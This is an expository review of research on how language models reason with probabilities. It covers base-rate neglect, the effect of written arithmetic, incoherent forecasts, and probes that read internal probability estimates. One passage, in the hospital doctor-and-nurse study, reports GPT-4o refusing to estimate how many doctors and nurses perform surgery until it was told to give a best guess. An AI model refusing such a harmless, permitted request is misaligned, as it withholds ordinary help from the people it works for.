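Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points, but using them in the average had almost no effect. When Jhang recalculated each weighted response as a plain average, the error changed by only 0.05 points. Jhang did not look inside the models to find out why asking for weights raised the error. One possibility, at least for Gemma, is that a rigid answer format replaced text in which the model would otherwise have calculated. Gemma's answers shrank from 110 tokens with one estimate to 52 with several, which is little more than the list itself.

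On an easier task, several estimates did reduce the error. The models had to combine the success rates of two groups, one making up 60% of the total and the other 40%. Weighted estimates lowered the average error from 7.89 points to 2.13, but almost all of the improvement came from Gemma. Written arithmetic lowered the error to zero.

A larger test of other models did not replicate a small pilot's finding that the order of the estimates affects error. In the pilot, which used four problems, GPT-4o-mini's error was 19.3 points when it listed five estimates freely and 7.3 when it first committed to a single number and then listed five in rising order. Jhang then ran a planned test of four other models on 12 base-rate scenarios, varying the opening number and the rising order separately. Averaged over the models, the opening number changed the error by 0.17 points and the rising order by 0.51,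 and neither change was distinguishable from chance.

### Unusual answer scales

Jhang also asked for probabilities on scales that do not end at 100. On a scale from 0 to 13, for example, a probability of 50% is 6.5. A model that tends to repeat "80%" from the text cannot do so on such a scale, which might lead it to work out an answer.

In the exploratory results, Qwen3-8B's average error fell from 32.9 points on the 0-to-100 scale to between 21 and 27 on the other scales, but Gemma's rose from 6.4 points to between 10 and 16. A planned test then used 16 scenarios, each asked twice, with the same four models as the arithmetic comparison. In that test, answer scales ending at 13 or 15 increased the average error whether the problem used percentages or counts.

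| Answer scale compared with 0 to 100 | Added error, percentages | Added error, counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | 6.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 0 to 15 | 6.8 points | 11.5 points |

When the problem gave percentages, the share of responses that repeated a figure from the text fell from 31% on the familiar scale to about 1% on the other two. Most figures in the text are too large for a scale that ends at 13 or 15, so the models could not give them as answers. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and checked again, the share that matched a figure from the problem had not clearly changed, so the drop is not evidence that the models were calculating the right answer instead.

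An unusual scale also adds a final conversion step for a model that is not writing down its working. In the exploratory test, gpt-oss-120b could reason before answering, and its average error stayed below 0.4 points on every scale.

### Computing compared with counting

The gain from computing is much larger than any gain from counts that researchers have measured in models, although there is no reliable estimate of the gain from counts. GPT-4's accuracy on two-event problems rose from 44% to 100% with Python, and written arithmetic removed about 85% of the average error in Jhang's planned comparison.

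The results fit the view that errors come from having too many steps to carry out at once. Accuracy fell as Nafar and colleagues added events, even though GPT-4 could still read every number, and recovered when code carried out the steps. The models could not have succeeded in the newly invented ProteinWorld by recalling a memorised answer, although they may well have recognised the type of problem. These problems do not really test the resemblance view, because they supplied the numbers and did not rely on a telling description.

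These results do not rule out that counts could help a model that answers immediately. The experiments that varied the calculation did not compare percentages with counts. The test of answer scales used both formats with thinking off, but had no condition in which the models wrote out the arithmetic.

Natural frequencies already include part of the calculation, so a fair experiment would also need the short percentages, which save steps without using counts. It would present each version of a problem twice, once with the answer limited to a few tokens and once with a request for written arithmetic.

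## What happens when the model must supply the numbers itself?

Few real judgments come with a stated hit rate, and many lack a base rate too. Someone who asks a model how likely it is that a tired patient has anaemia expects the model to find the numbers as well as combine them. The leading models of 2024 did this badly. Even when the prompt gave a base rate, a suggestive description could make them almost ignore it. When GPT-4o had to recall the base rate itself, it used a much higher figure in its calculation than it gave when asked for the base rate alone. The evidence on newer models is mostly about coherence, which means whether a set of stated probabilities follows the rules of probability. These models often contradict themselves across separate conversations, but the stronger ones seldom do so within one.

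### Taking information away

Li and Rui ran three tests in the summer of 2024. The table lists them in order, from the most information in the prompt to the least.

| What the prompt stated | Example | Dates in 2024 | Models reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Bayes' rule needs | A witness of known reliability describes an attacker | 1–5 August | 15 |
| The base rate and a description | A sketch of one professor out of 100 | 17–18 July | 6 |
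| Only a description | A sketch of a graduate student | 14 August | 5 |

The prompts specified the format of the final answer but did not request or forbid written steps. None of the models wrote a long chain of thought by default.

The leading models did well when every number was supplied. In one question, 15% of a city's people are at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that an attacker was that tall. Out of 100 possible attackers, the witness would call 12 of the 15 tall ones tall, and 17 of the 85 others. The probability that the attacker was tall is therefore 12 ÷ 29, or 41%. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large averaged 96% correct on this question, while a group of smaller or older models, including GPT-3.5, averaged 11%.

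The leading models' lowest score, 39%, came from a version with a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and contradicts the first. But Li and Rui's answer key gives 41% for this question too, which is correct only if the second witness's statement provides no evidence. If the two witnesses err independently, the answer is 23%. The low score may therefore be due more to the answer key than to the models' reasoning.

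### Seventy-five professors or twenty-five

For the second test, Li and Rui adapted the engineers-and-lawyers problem. They told the models that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors and written a description of each. In one version, 75 of the professors worked in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The prompt gave a randomly chosen description of a man called Jason and asked the model to "indicate" the probability that he was one of the computer scientists.

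Nobody knows how much more often such a description fits a computer scientist than a humanities professor, so no single answer is correct. Li and Rui avoided this problem by comparing the answers to the two versions. Write L for the likelihood ratio of the description. By the odds form of Bayes' rule,

posterior odds with 75 computer scientists = (75 ÷ 25) × L = 3L

posterior odds with 25 computer scientists = (25 ÷ 75) × L = L ÷ 3

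Dividing the first odds by the second gives 9, whatever the value of L. For example, if the description is four times as likely for a computer scientist, the odds are 12 to 1 in the first version and 4 to 3 in the second, which are probabilities of 92% and 57%. A model can use any L, but if it uses the same L both times and follows Bayes' rule, the odds in its two answers must differ by a factor of 9.

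Li and Rui used three descriptions of Jason. In the plain one, he is able, motivated and well liked. In another he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, and in the third he is imaginative, emotional and "not particularly technical". They put each question to each model at least 300 times and averaged the answers. The last column of the table converts the results for the coding description to the slope Jhang used, where 1 means the base rate has its full weight and 0 means it has none.

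| Model | Ratio, plain description | Ratio, coding description | Ratio, humanities description | Slope, coding description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 0.19 |

With the coding description, GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when there were 75 computer scientists in the group and 74% when there were 25. If the first answer was right, the second should have been 28%, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. The base rate would make little difference if the description were strong enough to put both answers near 100%, but both were in the seventies.

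People neglect the base rate here too, though less than most of these models did. In earlier experiments with groups of 70 and 30, where the correct ratio is 5.44, people's answers had a ratio of about 2. That corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.41, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro matched.

The ratios of 9 for the plain description are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they appear. Three of the models answered 75% in one version and 25% in the other. Those answers are sensible if the description carries no information, but a model can also produce them by copying the base rate from the prompt.

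The models neglected the base rate even though the prompt gave it as counts of professors. To be in natural frequencies, the problem would also have needed the number of professors of each kind who fit the description. In practice, though, a user could often write only the base rate as a count.

### From "indicate" to "compute"

Li and Rui then changed one word, asking GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, and the model worked through Bayes' rule step by step.

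| Description and group | Answer to "indicate" | Answer to "compute" |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 75 computer scientists | 78% | 95% |
| Coding, 25 computer scientists | 74% | 67% |
| Humanities, 75 computer scientists | 24% | 41% |
| Humanities, 25 computer scientists | 24% | 8% |

The ratio rose from 1.25 to about 10 for the coding description and from 1.04 to 8.5 for the humanities one. Replacing "probability" with "posterior" or "posterior probability" had a similar effect. GPT-4o could evidently apply the rule but had not done so in response to the original question. The resemblance account predicts this. The result also fits the general finding that written steps help, because "compute" changed both the wording and how much working the model wrote down.

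The new answers are consistent but may not be accurate. Both answers for the coding description imply that it is about six times as likely for a computer scientist as for a humanities professor. That ratio came from GPT-4o itself, and the experiment had no way to check whether it should have been three or thirty. Li and Rui reported results for the changed wording only for GPT-4o.

### A base rate that grows in use

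In the third test the models had to supply all the numbers themselves. They read a sketch of Adam, a quiet and intelligent graduate student who likes puzzles, plants and animals, and estimated the probability that he was studying each of three subjects. In separate conversations they estimated what share of American graduate students studied each subject, and how similar Adam was to a typical student in that subject. These are GPT-4o's average answers when it considered the three subjects together.

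| Subject | Share of graduate students | Similarity to Adam, from 0 to 1 | Probability for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 0.90 | 62% |
| Computer science | 13% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Business administration | 20% | 0.26 | 9% |

The probabilities rose with similarity and were inversely related to the base rates. The other four models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large) showed the same pattern. The correlation between probability and similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the five models, although each used only 12 data points from three subjects.

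Judging by similarity would be justified if the sketch were strong enough evidence. To rule this out, Li and Rui asked the models how probable the sketch was if Adam studied a given subject and if he did not. For agriculture, GPT-4o answered 75% and 74%, a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so the sketch should have left the 4% prior almost unchanged.

This check is less convincing than it looks, because GPT-4o's answers contradict one another. It put the probability of the sketch at 74% for students outside agriculture but 13% for students outside business. Those two groups overlap heavily, so the figures can't both be right. The model seems to have overlooked the "not" in each question and rated how well the sketch suited the subject named.

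A better reason to think that GPT-4o neglected the base rate is the size of the change. Going from 4% to 62% requires a likelihood ratio of about 39. A fondness for animals is surely more common among future vets than among other students, but a sketch this vague, half of which would suit any good student, is unlikely to fit future vets 39 times as often. A likelihood ratio of 5 would raise 4% only to 17%.

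Li and Rui tried four rewordings on GPT-4o, each more explicit than the last. Asking for a "posterior conditional probability", asking the model to "compute" it, and naming Bayes' rule left the figure for agriculture between 59% and 68%. GPT-4o's answers mentioned the rule but still compared Adam with typical students. The model calculated step by step only when prompted to estimate the base rate and the two conditional probabilities and then combine them, and the figure fell to 39%.

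Even then the inputs were unreliable. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o separately for the share of students in agriculture, it said between 2% and 4%, but in the calculation it used anything from 10% to 30%. If it started from 20% and reached 39%, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.6. With a base rate of 4%, the same evidence would give 10%. The model would have used the right formula, but its answer would be about four times too high by its own earlier estimate.

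The sketch may have raised the model's estimate of the base rate, since the model had already read that Adam loved animals. Part of the increase could also have a more innocent explanation, that GPT-4o treated the three listed subjects as the only possibilities. In that case, agriculture's share would be about 11% by the model's own figures. But the original prompt said that other subjects existed, and this explanation would not account for estimates as high as 30%.

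In the test with Jason, the prompt included the base rate, but GPT-4o ignored it until a word in the prompt led it to calculate. In the test with Adam, GPT-4o eventually did the calculation but used the wrong base rate. Its answers were consistent with Bayes' rule only when the prompt both stated the base rate and explicitly asked for a calculation. This is a comparison across experiments, and the two tests differ in other ways. The result does agree with Li and Rui's advice, which is to include base rates in prompts because models struggle to recall them.

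### Doctors, nurses and evidence that settles the matter

A model's answer can also be compared with numbers that the model has supplied in the same conversation. Vitali and Banaji (2026) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and they answered directly because the prompts told them to reply with only numbers in a fixed format.

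Vitali and Banaji told each model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the probability that the man was the doctor. They then told it that the man (or, in half the conversations, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and asked for the probability again. The model also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji put the first estimate and these percentages into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's second estimate. They ran 420 conversations with each model and compared the answers with those of 294 people from a 2019 study by Banaji and two other colleagues.

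| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability that the man is the doctor, before the evidence | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Share who said that 0% of nurses perform surgery | 34.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Share who were 100% certain after the evidence | 34.0% | 6.2% | 63.1% |

If no nurse ever performs surgery, whoever performed it is certainly the doctor. The models' own figures therefore implied an answer of 100% almost every time. Their average answers were close, at 95% to 99%, but the shortfall was consistent enough to be statistically significant. GPT-4o's typical answer of 95% would have matched its other figures if it had estimated that about 4% of male nurses perform surgery. The inconsistency could therefore come from an estimate of zero that should have been a small percentage.

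Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models perform Bayesian reasoning well enough for practical purposes. But their test could hardly have detected a failure to use base rates, because an infinite likelihood ratio leads to certainty from any starting probability between 0% and 100%. A model that ignored the base rate completely would have done just as well. A useful version of the test would replace surgery with weaker evidence. The 2019 study included such conditions, in which the person had given CPR or a sponge bath, but Vitali and Banaji left them out.

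The order of the questions strongly affected the answers. When Claude first had to state how many nurses perform surgery, it gave a final probability of 100% in all 210 conversations, using the figure of 0% already in the text. When that question came last, its median final answer was 95%. Claude's starting estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor moved even more, from a median of 71% with the surgery questions first to 50% with them last, which makes it a poor base rate to use in any formula. GPT-4o's final answers shifted in the opposite direction, from a median of 95% with those questions first to 99% with them last. People's answers also depended on the order.

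GPT-4o also refused to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery when this was the opening question. It complied after the researchers told it to give its best guess and not worry about a source.

The "hypocrisy" of the title comes from a further experiment. Each model solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, then rated a person who thought that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this person from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median ratings were 2 and Claude's were 1, compared with 3 to 4 from people. Vitali and Banaji argue that the models condemned someone for using a base rate as the models themselves had.

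Vitali and Banaji's own data suggest that the models' accuracy ratings were consistent with their probability estimates. If nurses never perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both done so are equally certain to be doctors, and the person in the story is wrong. In the hospital problem, after learning about the surgery, GPT-4o gave an average probability of being the doctor of 96% for a man and 95% for a woman, and Claude gave 98% and 99%. People's averages were 86% and 78%, so the charge of inconsistency fits them better. The models' very low fairness ratings may still reflect a learned aversion to generalisations about men and women, which Vitali and Banaji also consider.

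### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Coherence tests need no correct answer, which makes them useful for questions about the future or about single cases. An early one was *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, in which Zhu and Griffiths (2024) checked models' judgments against identities, equations that any set of probabilities must satisfy. For example,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

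To be consistent, someone who gives rain a 60% chance, wind 50% and both together 40% must give "rain or wind" 70%. Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' judgments often broke such rules, with systematic deviations like those of people. When they repeated a question, the models' answers also varied, most for events with mid-range probabilities.

In a more recent test, based on a June 2026 set of questions about future events in politics, markets and other areas, Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions. These examples come from Gemini 2.5 Pro at a low reasoning setting, with each question in a separate conversation.

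| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| A stricter condition cannot be more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| The same event has the same probability in other words | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

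Each contradiction exposes anyone who bets on the model's probabilities to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. At a probability of 35%, a bettor would be willing to pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event occurs. On the Taiwan questions, the bettor would pay 35 cents for one ticket and 88 cents for the other. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.23 to receive $1 and loses 23 cents.

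The test had ten scenarios for each rule and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning on, and Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that does not reason before answering. When the questions came in separate conversations, the model contradicted itself in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, with its earlier answers in context, Gemini contradicted itself in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Qwen2.5-32B also improved markedly.

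The rates across conversations probably overstate how inconsistent the models are. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers. A model that gave 30% and then 32% for the identical question would have failed. Some of the paired questions were also not exactly equivalent. One pair covered whether Elon Musk would be "removed" as Tesla's chief executive and whether he would still hold the post in January 2027, but if he resigned, the answer to both would be no. Another pair treated courts "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily. Qwen2.5-32B reasonably gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down. But noise and loose wording can hardly explain a total of 123% for Taiwan.

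Filbry and colleagues think that the models can apply the basic rules but lack a set of beliefs that persists between conversations. The improvement within a conversation fits this view, but it may be shallow. A model that has just written 35% for an event need only subtract to get 65% for its opposite, which makes the two answers consistent but doesn't make the first any better. In the hospital problem, Claude's final answers became perfectly consistent once it had written down its figure for nurses, although that figure was implausibly absolute.

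Coherence is harder to maintain when a model has to update its probabilities, as Filbry and colleagues found in 20 Questions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, made a similar comparison with four fixed hypotheses. They combined a model's stated base rates and likelihoods and measured how far its stated posterior probabilities were from the result. The models did not follow Bayes' rule consistently.

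Larger models do better on this kind of test, at least before developers train them to follow instructions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a score for how closely a model's change of belief agrees with Bayes' rule when evidence appears in the prompt. Across five families of models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable models were more coherent. The study included no models after preference training, so it cannot test Li and Rui's conjecture that such training causes base-rate neglect, but it does provide a baseline for comparing models before and after that training.

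## What do the errors show about how models represent probability?

Measurements of what happens inside language models show that some form fairly accurate internal estimates of probability, but that these estimates only partly determine the models' answers and actions. Such measurements are better evidence than the consistency of a model's answers. Inconsistent answers don't establish that a model has no internal representation of a probability. That inference assumes that a system holding a probability as one internal quantity would answer equivalent problems alike, and that models sometimes answer them differently, and neither assumption is secure. Equal answers to two problems also don't establish that the model represents both in the same way.

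### Different answers, same quantity?

The first premise leaves out the steps between the internal quantity and the answer. Suppose a model encodes a hit rate the same way whether the text gives it as "80%" or "8 of 10". The mammography problem still takes five operations in percentages but only two in natural frequencies. If each operation independently succeeds 95% of the time, the model solves 77% of the problems in percentages and 90% of those in natural frequencies, and the gap comes entirely from the extra arithmetic.

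Errors can also arise earlier, when a model reads the problem. It may encode 9.6% correctly but take it as a share of all women instead of healthy women. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 contain likely examples of both kinds of error, which accuracy scores alone don't distinguish. GPT-4 listed every probability in Nafar and colleagues' networks correctly but still combined them wrongly, whereas GPT-4o seems to have overlooked the word "not" in Li and Rui's questions about a graduate student.

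The second premise needs checking case by case. Some differences between formats come only from how the answers were marked, as when Atta-Duncan's marking program could not read scientific notation. Others may be partly noise, as with Gemini's conflicting forecasts in separate conversations. In Jhang's main experiment, where models could write out their steps, there was practically no difference between formats.

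Two versions of a problem may not be equivalent even if they state the same proportion. In textbook problems, "8 of 10" is an exact proportion, but as data it is a small sample. An observer who initially considered every hit rate equally likely, and then saw a test flag 8 of 10 cases, should put the probability that it flags the next one at 75%. After 800 of 1,000, the probability would be 79.9%. "80%" gives no sample size, so a model might have a good reason to treat the three expressions differently.

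Even a real, repeatable difference would have several possible explanations. The model might hold one quantity and fail to use it, or hold separate quantities for different kinds of text. A model could encode the 1%, the 80% and the 9.6% perfectly and never compute the 7.8%, so evidence that models represent the numbers they read is not evidence that they represent a posterior probability.

### Same answers, different beliefs

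Jhang's near-perfect scores don't show that a model which answers 8.33% in both formats represents the same estimate in both. Once the model has written "90 ÷ 1,080", it only has to finish a division, so nothing inside it needs to correspond to 8.33% until just before it writes the answer. A right answer can also follow from a bad argument, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's did in Araya's card puzzle.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this inference in November 2026 with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

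p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Starting from a uniform prior, 1 head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% estimate of the chance of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51.2%. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. As the coin example shows, two beliefs can have the same content but very different weights.

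To measure weight, they gave a model old evidence with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted

new estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

weight = m × a ÷ S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64 ÷ 82 and S is 16 ÷ 82. Since a ÷ S is 4, the weight is 16 × 4 = 64, which equals the number of old tosses.

Li and colleagues presented the same 64 tosses either as a full list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. Nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, then gave estimates without reasoning first. Depending on the model, the list carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In five of the six models that could be examined in detail, a list and a summary that had produced the same estimate led to different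 estimates after the same 16 new tosses, so the models' underlying beliefs had differed even when their answers matched.

When the counts were written out beforehand in a reasoning step, the models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. They followed the written count even when it was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time by rereading the text. If so, the agreement between formats in Jhang's experiment could come more from the written steps than from a common internal quantity.

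This is the closest thing to a test of percentages against counts, but it compares lists with summaries, and both consist of cases. Li and colleagues also tested a stated probability, but they attributed it to a source of a given reliability, which changed the evidence as well as the format. The result there also depended on how the question was worded. With one wording, new tosses did not change the estimate at all, while with another that had the same correct answer, the stated probability had as much weight as 54 tosses.

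### What a probe can read

Researchers look beyond a model's answers by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them per token in every layer. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from these activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers fit the weights on texts for which they know the correct value, then test the probe on new texts.

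If the probe works, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the quantity, or doing part of the inference itself. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because the model could store the quantity in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, ran into one of these problems. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to distinguish prompts that invite a bias from control prompts, and reached over 99% accuracy. But only the control prompts began with an instruction to think carefully. Accuracy was almost perfect even in the earliest layers, where a network has barely begun to process meaning, and Huang and colleagues recognised from this that the probes were detecting the instruction. They then gave both kinds of prompt similar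 guidance, which encouraged trust in mental shortcuts in one version and discouraged it in the other. Accuracy for judgement biases still averaged 99.8% and was near-perfect in most layers. The two versions still tell the model to do different things, so these probes may also be detecting the instruction.

### Numbers as strings and as sizes

A model receives a base rate as text and has to interpret it before using it. The text "911", for example, may be a quantity or an emergency telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reply with only a similarity rating for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

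Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Numerical distance depends on the ratio of the numbers, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Numerical distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings on average, edit distance alone for 21%, and both together for 73%. Labelling the numbers as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B found the same mixture of numerical and edit distance in the model's internal representations.

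The mixture can affect decisions. In one task, the model had to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to 785 parts per million. The options were 685 and 791. The second is much closer, but 685 shares more digits with the target. On three-digit problems like this one, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube with more matching digits 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 0.02% of the time. Marjieh and colleagues did not test percentages, but the same confusion could be harmful there, because "80%" differs from "8%" by one character and from "79%" by two.

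A model can also encode the size of a number and fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time when they answered directly after one worked example. They made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. Linear probes trained on the same models' activations picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they had many training examples and the models had only one, but the models evidently contained information that they did not use in their answers. GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, answered 94% correctly.

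Their results also show how hard it is to establish that two formats share a representation. A probe trained on both notations predicted the logarithm of a number's size almost perfectly. But it could have done just as well if the model kept the size of ordinary decimals in one set of activations and the size of numbers in scientific notation in another, with each set inactive when the other was in use. The probe would only have to add the two sets together. Training a probe on one notation and testing it on the other is more informative. When Yuchi and colleagues did this, the share of variation the probe explained fell to 56% in one direction and 34% in the other. That drop does not prove that the representations are separate, because a probe trained on only one notation may rely on features specific to that notation.

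Researchers have not agreed on the geometry of these representations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists earlier findings that models arrange numbers along lines, in circles or on a helix. The representation may be stable within a model, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes fitted to one layer generalise to others. These findings all concern numbers that appear in the text, but the model usually has to produce a posterior probability that the text does not state.

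### Teaching a model to be Bayesian

The most detailed search for internal posterior probabilities used models that had learned to imitate Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues describe the training method, Bayesian teaching, in a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*. The language model trains on the recommendations that a program applying Bayes' rule makes over many examples of a task, rather than on the correct answers.

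In each of the five rounds of their task, the model sees three flights with their departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the traveller prefers. The traveller gives each feature a fixed weight from −1 to 1 and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. The Bayesian program starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. If the traveller takes a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, weights that favour low prices become more probable.

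Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined what this training does inside a model (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, October 2026). They compared three versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B: the original, one trained on the program's recommendations, and one trained on the traveller's true choices. All three answered directly with a single digit for the flight. The original agreed with the Bayesian program about a third of the time, no better than chance.

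A likely advantage of training on the program's recommendations is that they depend only on evidence the model has seen, although even in the fifth round they match the traveller's choice only 81% of the time. The true choice often depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so a model can't learn from it how much it can infer from the evidence.

The correct prior was the program's probabilities after four rounds, and the correct posterior was its probabilities after five. The probes decoded each feature separately, as a distribution over its five possible weights. The likelihood was harder to determine, so Tsvilodub and colleagues approximated it by the change in the program's probabilities from the third round to the fourth, which a probe predicted from the change in the model's activations. The scores in the table are the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the decoded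 distributions from the correct ones, so lower is better. A uniform distribution over the five weights would score between 0.62 and 0.77 on the prior, depending on the feature.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian program | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program's recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Divergence of the decoded prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Divergence of the decoded posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
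| Correlation of the decoded update with the correct one | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Correct response to an inserted prior | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement if the program uses the decoded prior | 86% | 78% |

The probes could recover all three quantities from the middle layers of both trained models. They recovered far less from the original model, so training must have put most of the information there. The correlations of 0.59 and 0.53 are moderate, so the evidence for an internal likelihood is weaker than for the prior.

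How close the model's recommendation came to the program's in a particular conversation was predicted by how well the probes could decode the choice, but not by how well they could decode the prior. The result for the choice is not very surprising, because the probe read it when the model was about to write its digit. The prior could still matter, because the models failed most often when the flights were almost equally good, and even an accurate prior may leave such choices close to random.

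To find out whether the models used the prior, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed it. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations that pointed to a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and blended the average into other conversations. If a model used its prior, its recommendation should then change whenever the program's would change under the same new prior. The fifth row of the table gives equal weight to cases that called for a change and cases that did not, so a model unaffected by the insertion would score about 50%. The model trained on the Bayesian program clearly responded, but the other hardly did, although it also had a readable prior. Inserting random activations barely changed any answers.

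The prior remained readable in the upper layers, but changing it there had no effect. Changing it at a single token in a single layer had no effect either, so whatever serves as the model's prior is spread across many places. This is evidence against the idea that the model looks up a single stored quantity.

For the last row of the table, an exact calculation from the model's decoded prior replaced the model's decision. This raised agreement by only 2 points for the model trained on the Bayesian program but by 9 for the other model. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first model uses its beliefs about as well as their quality allows, while the second has information that it fails to use. They found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All of these are small models from 2024 trained on this task, and the evidence came as choices rather than stated probabilities. The study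 shows that a language model can acquire something like an internal prior, but it does not show whether an ordinary model forms one when it reads about mammograms.

### Beliefs that do not reach the action

Models without such training also contain estimates that they use poorly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, including a version of poker. They used linear probes on the models' activations just before each move to estimate facts such as an opponent's card, and also asked the models to state the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of the five comparisons. The exception was a guessing game about a secret word, for which they had to use a different method to read the activations.

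The probes might have worked out the hidden facts themselves, so Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt, without the language model. These predictors came close to the probes only at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which is little more than counting past moves. On two harder quantities they did no better than chance, so the language models must have done some of the inference.

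The models made little use of the beliefs decoded from their internal states. Choosing the best move according to these beliefs would have improved the result in about 95% of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt influenced the models' moves more strongly than the internal versions did, but the models did not consistently earn more points. Telling a model what it already "believes" is therefore not enough if it cannot turn a probability into a good decision. The beliefs also drifted from Bayes' rule over long games.

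With the professor sketches, GPT-4o ignored a stated base rate until the prompt asked it to "compute". This could reflect such a gap, but it could equally be that the model formed no posterior until it wrote one down. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's activations to find out which.

Work on written reasoning suggests that models hold useful intermediate results internally as well as in their text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write a chain of thought. They then copied the activations from one of its tokens into a second run, where the prompt asked only for the answer. About 17% of the copied states made Llama answer correctly, and 28% did so for Qwen.

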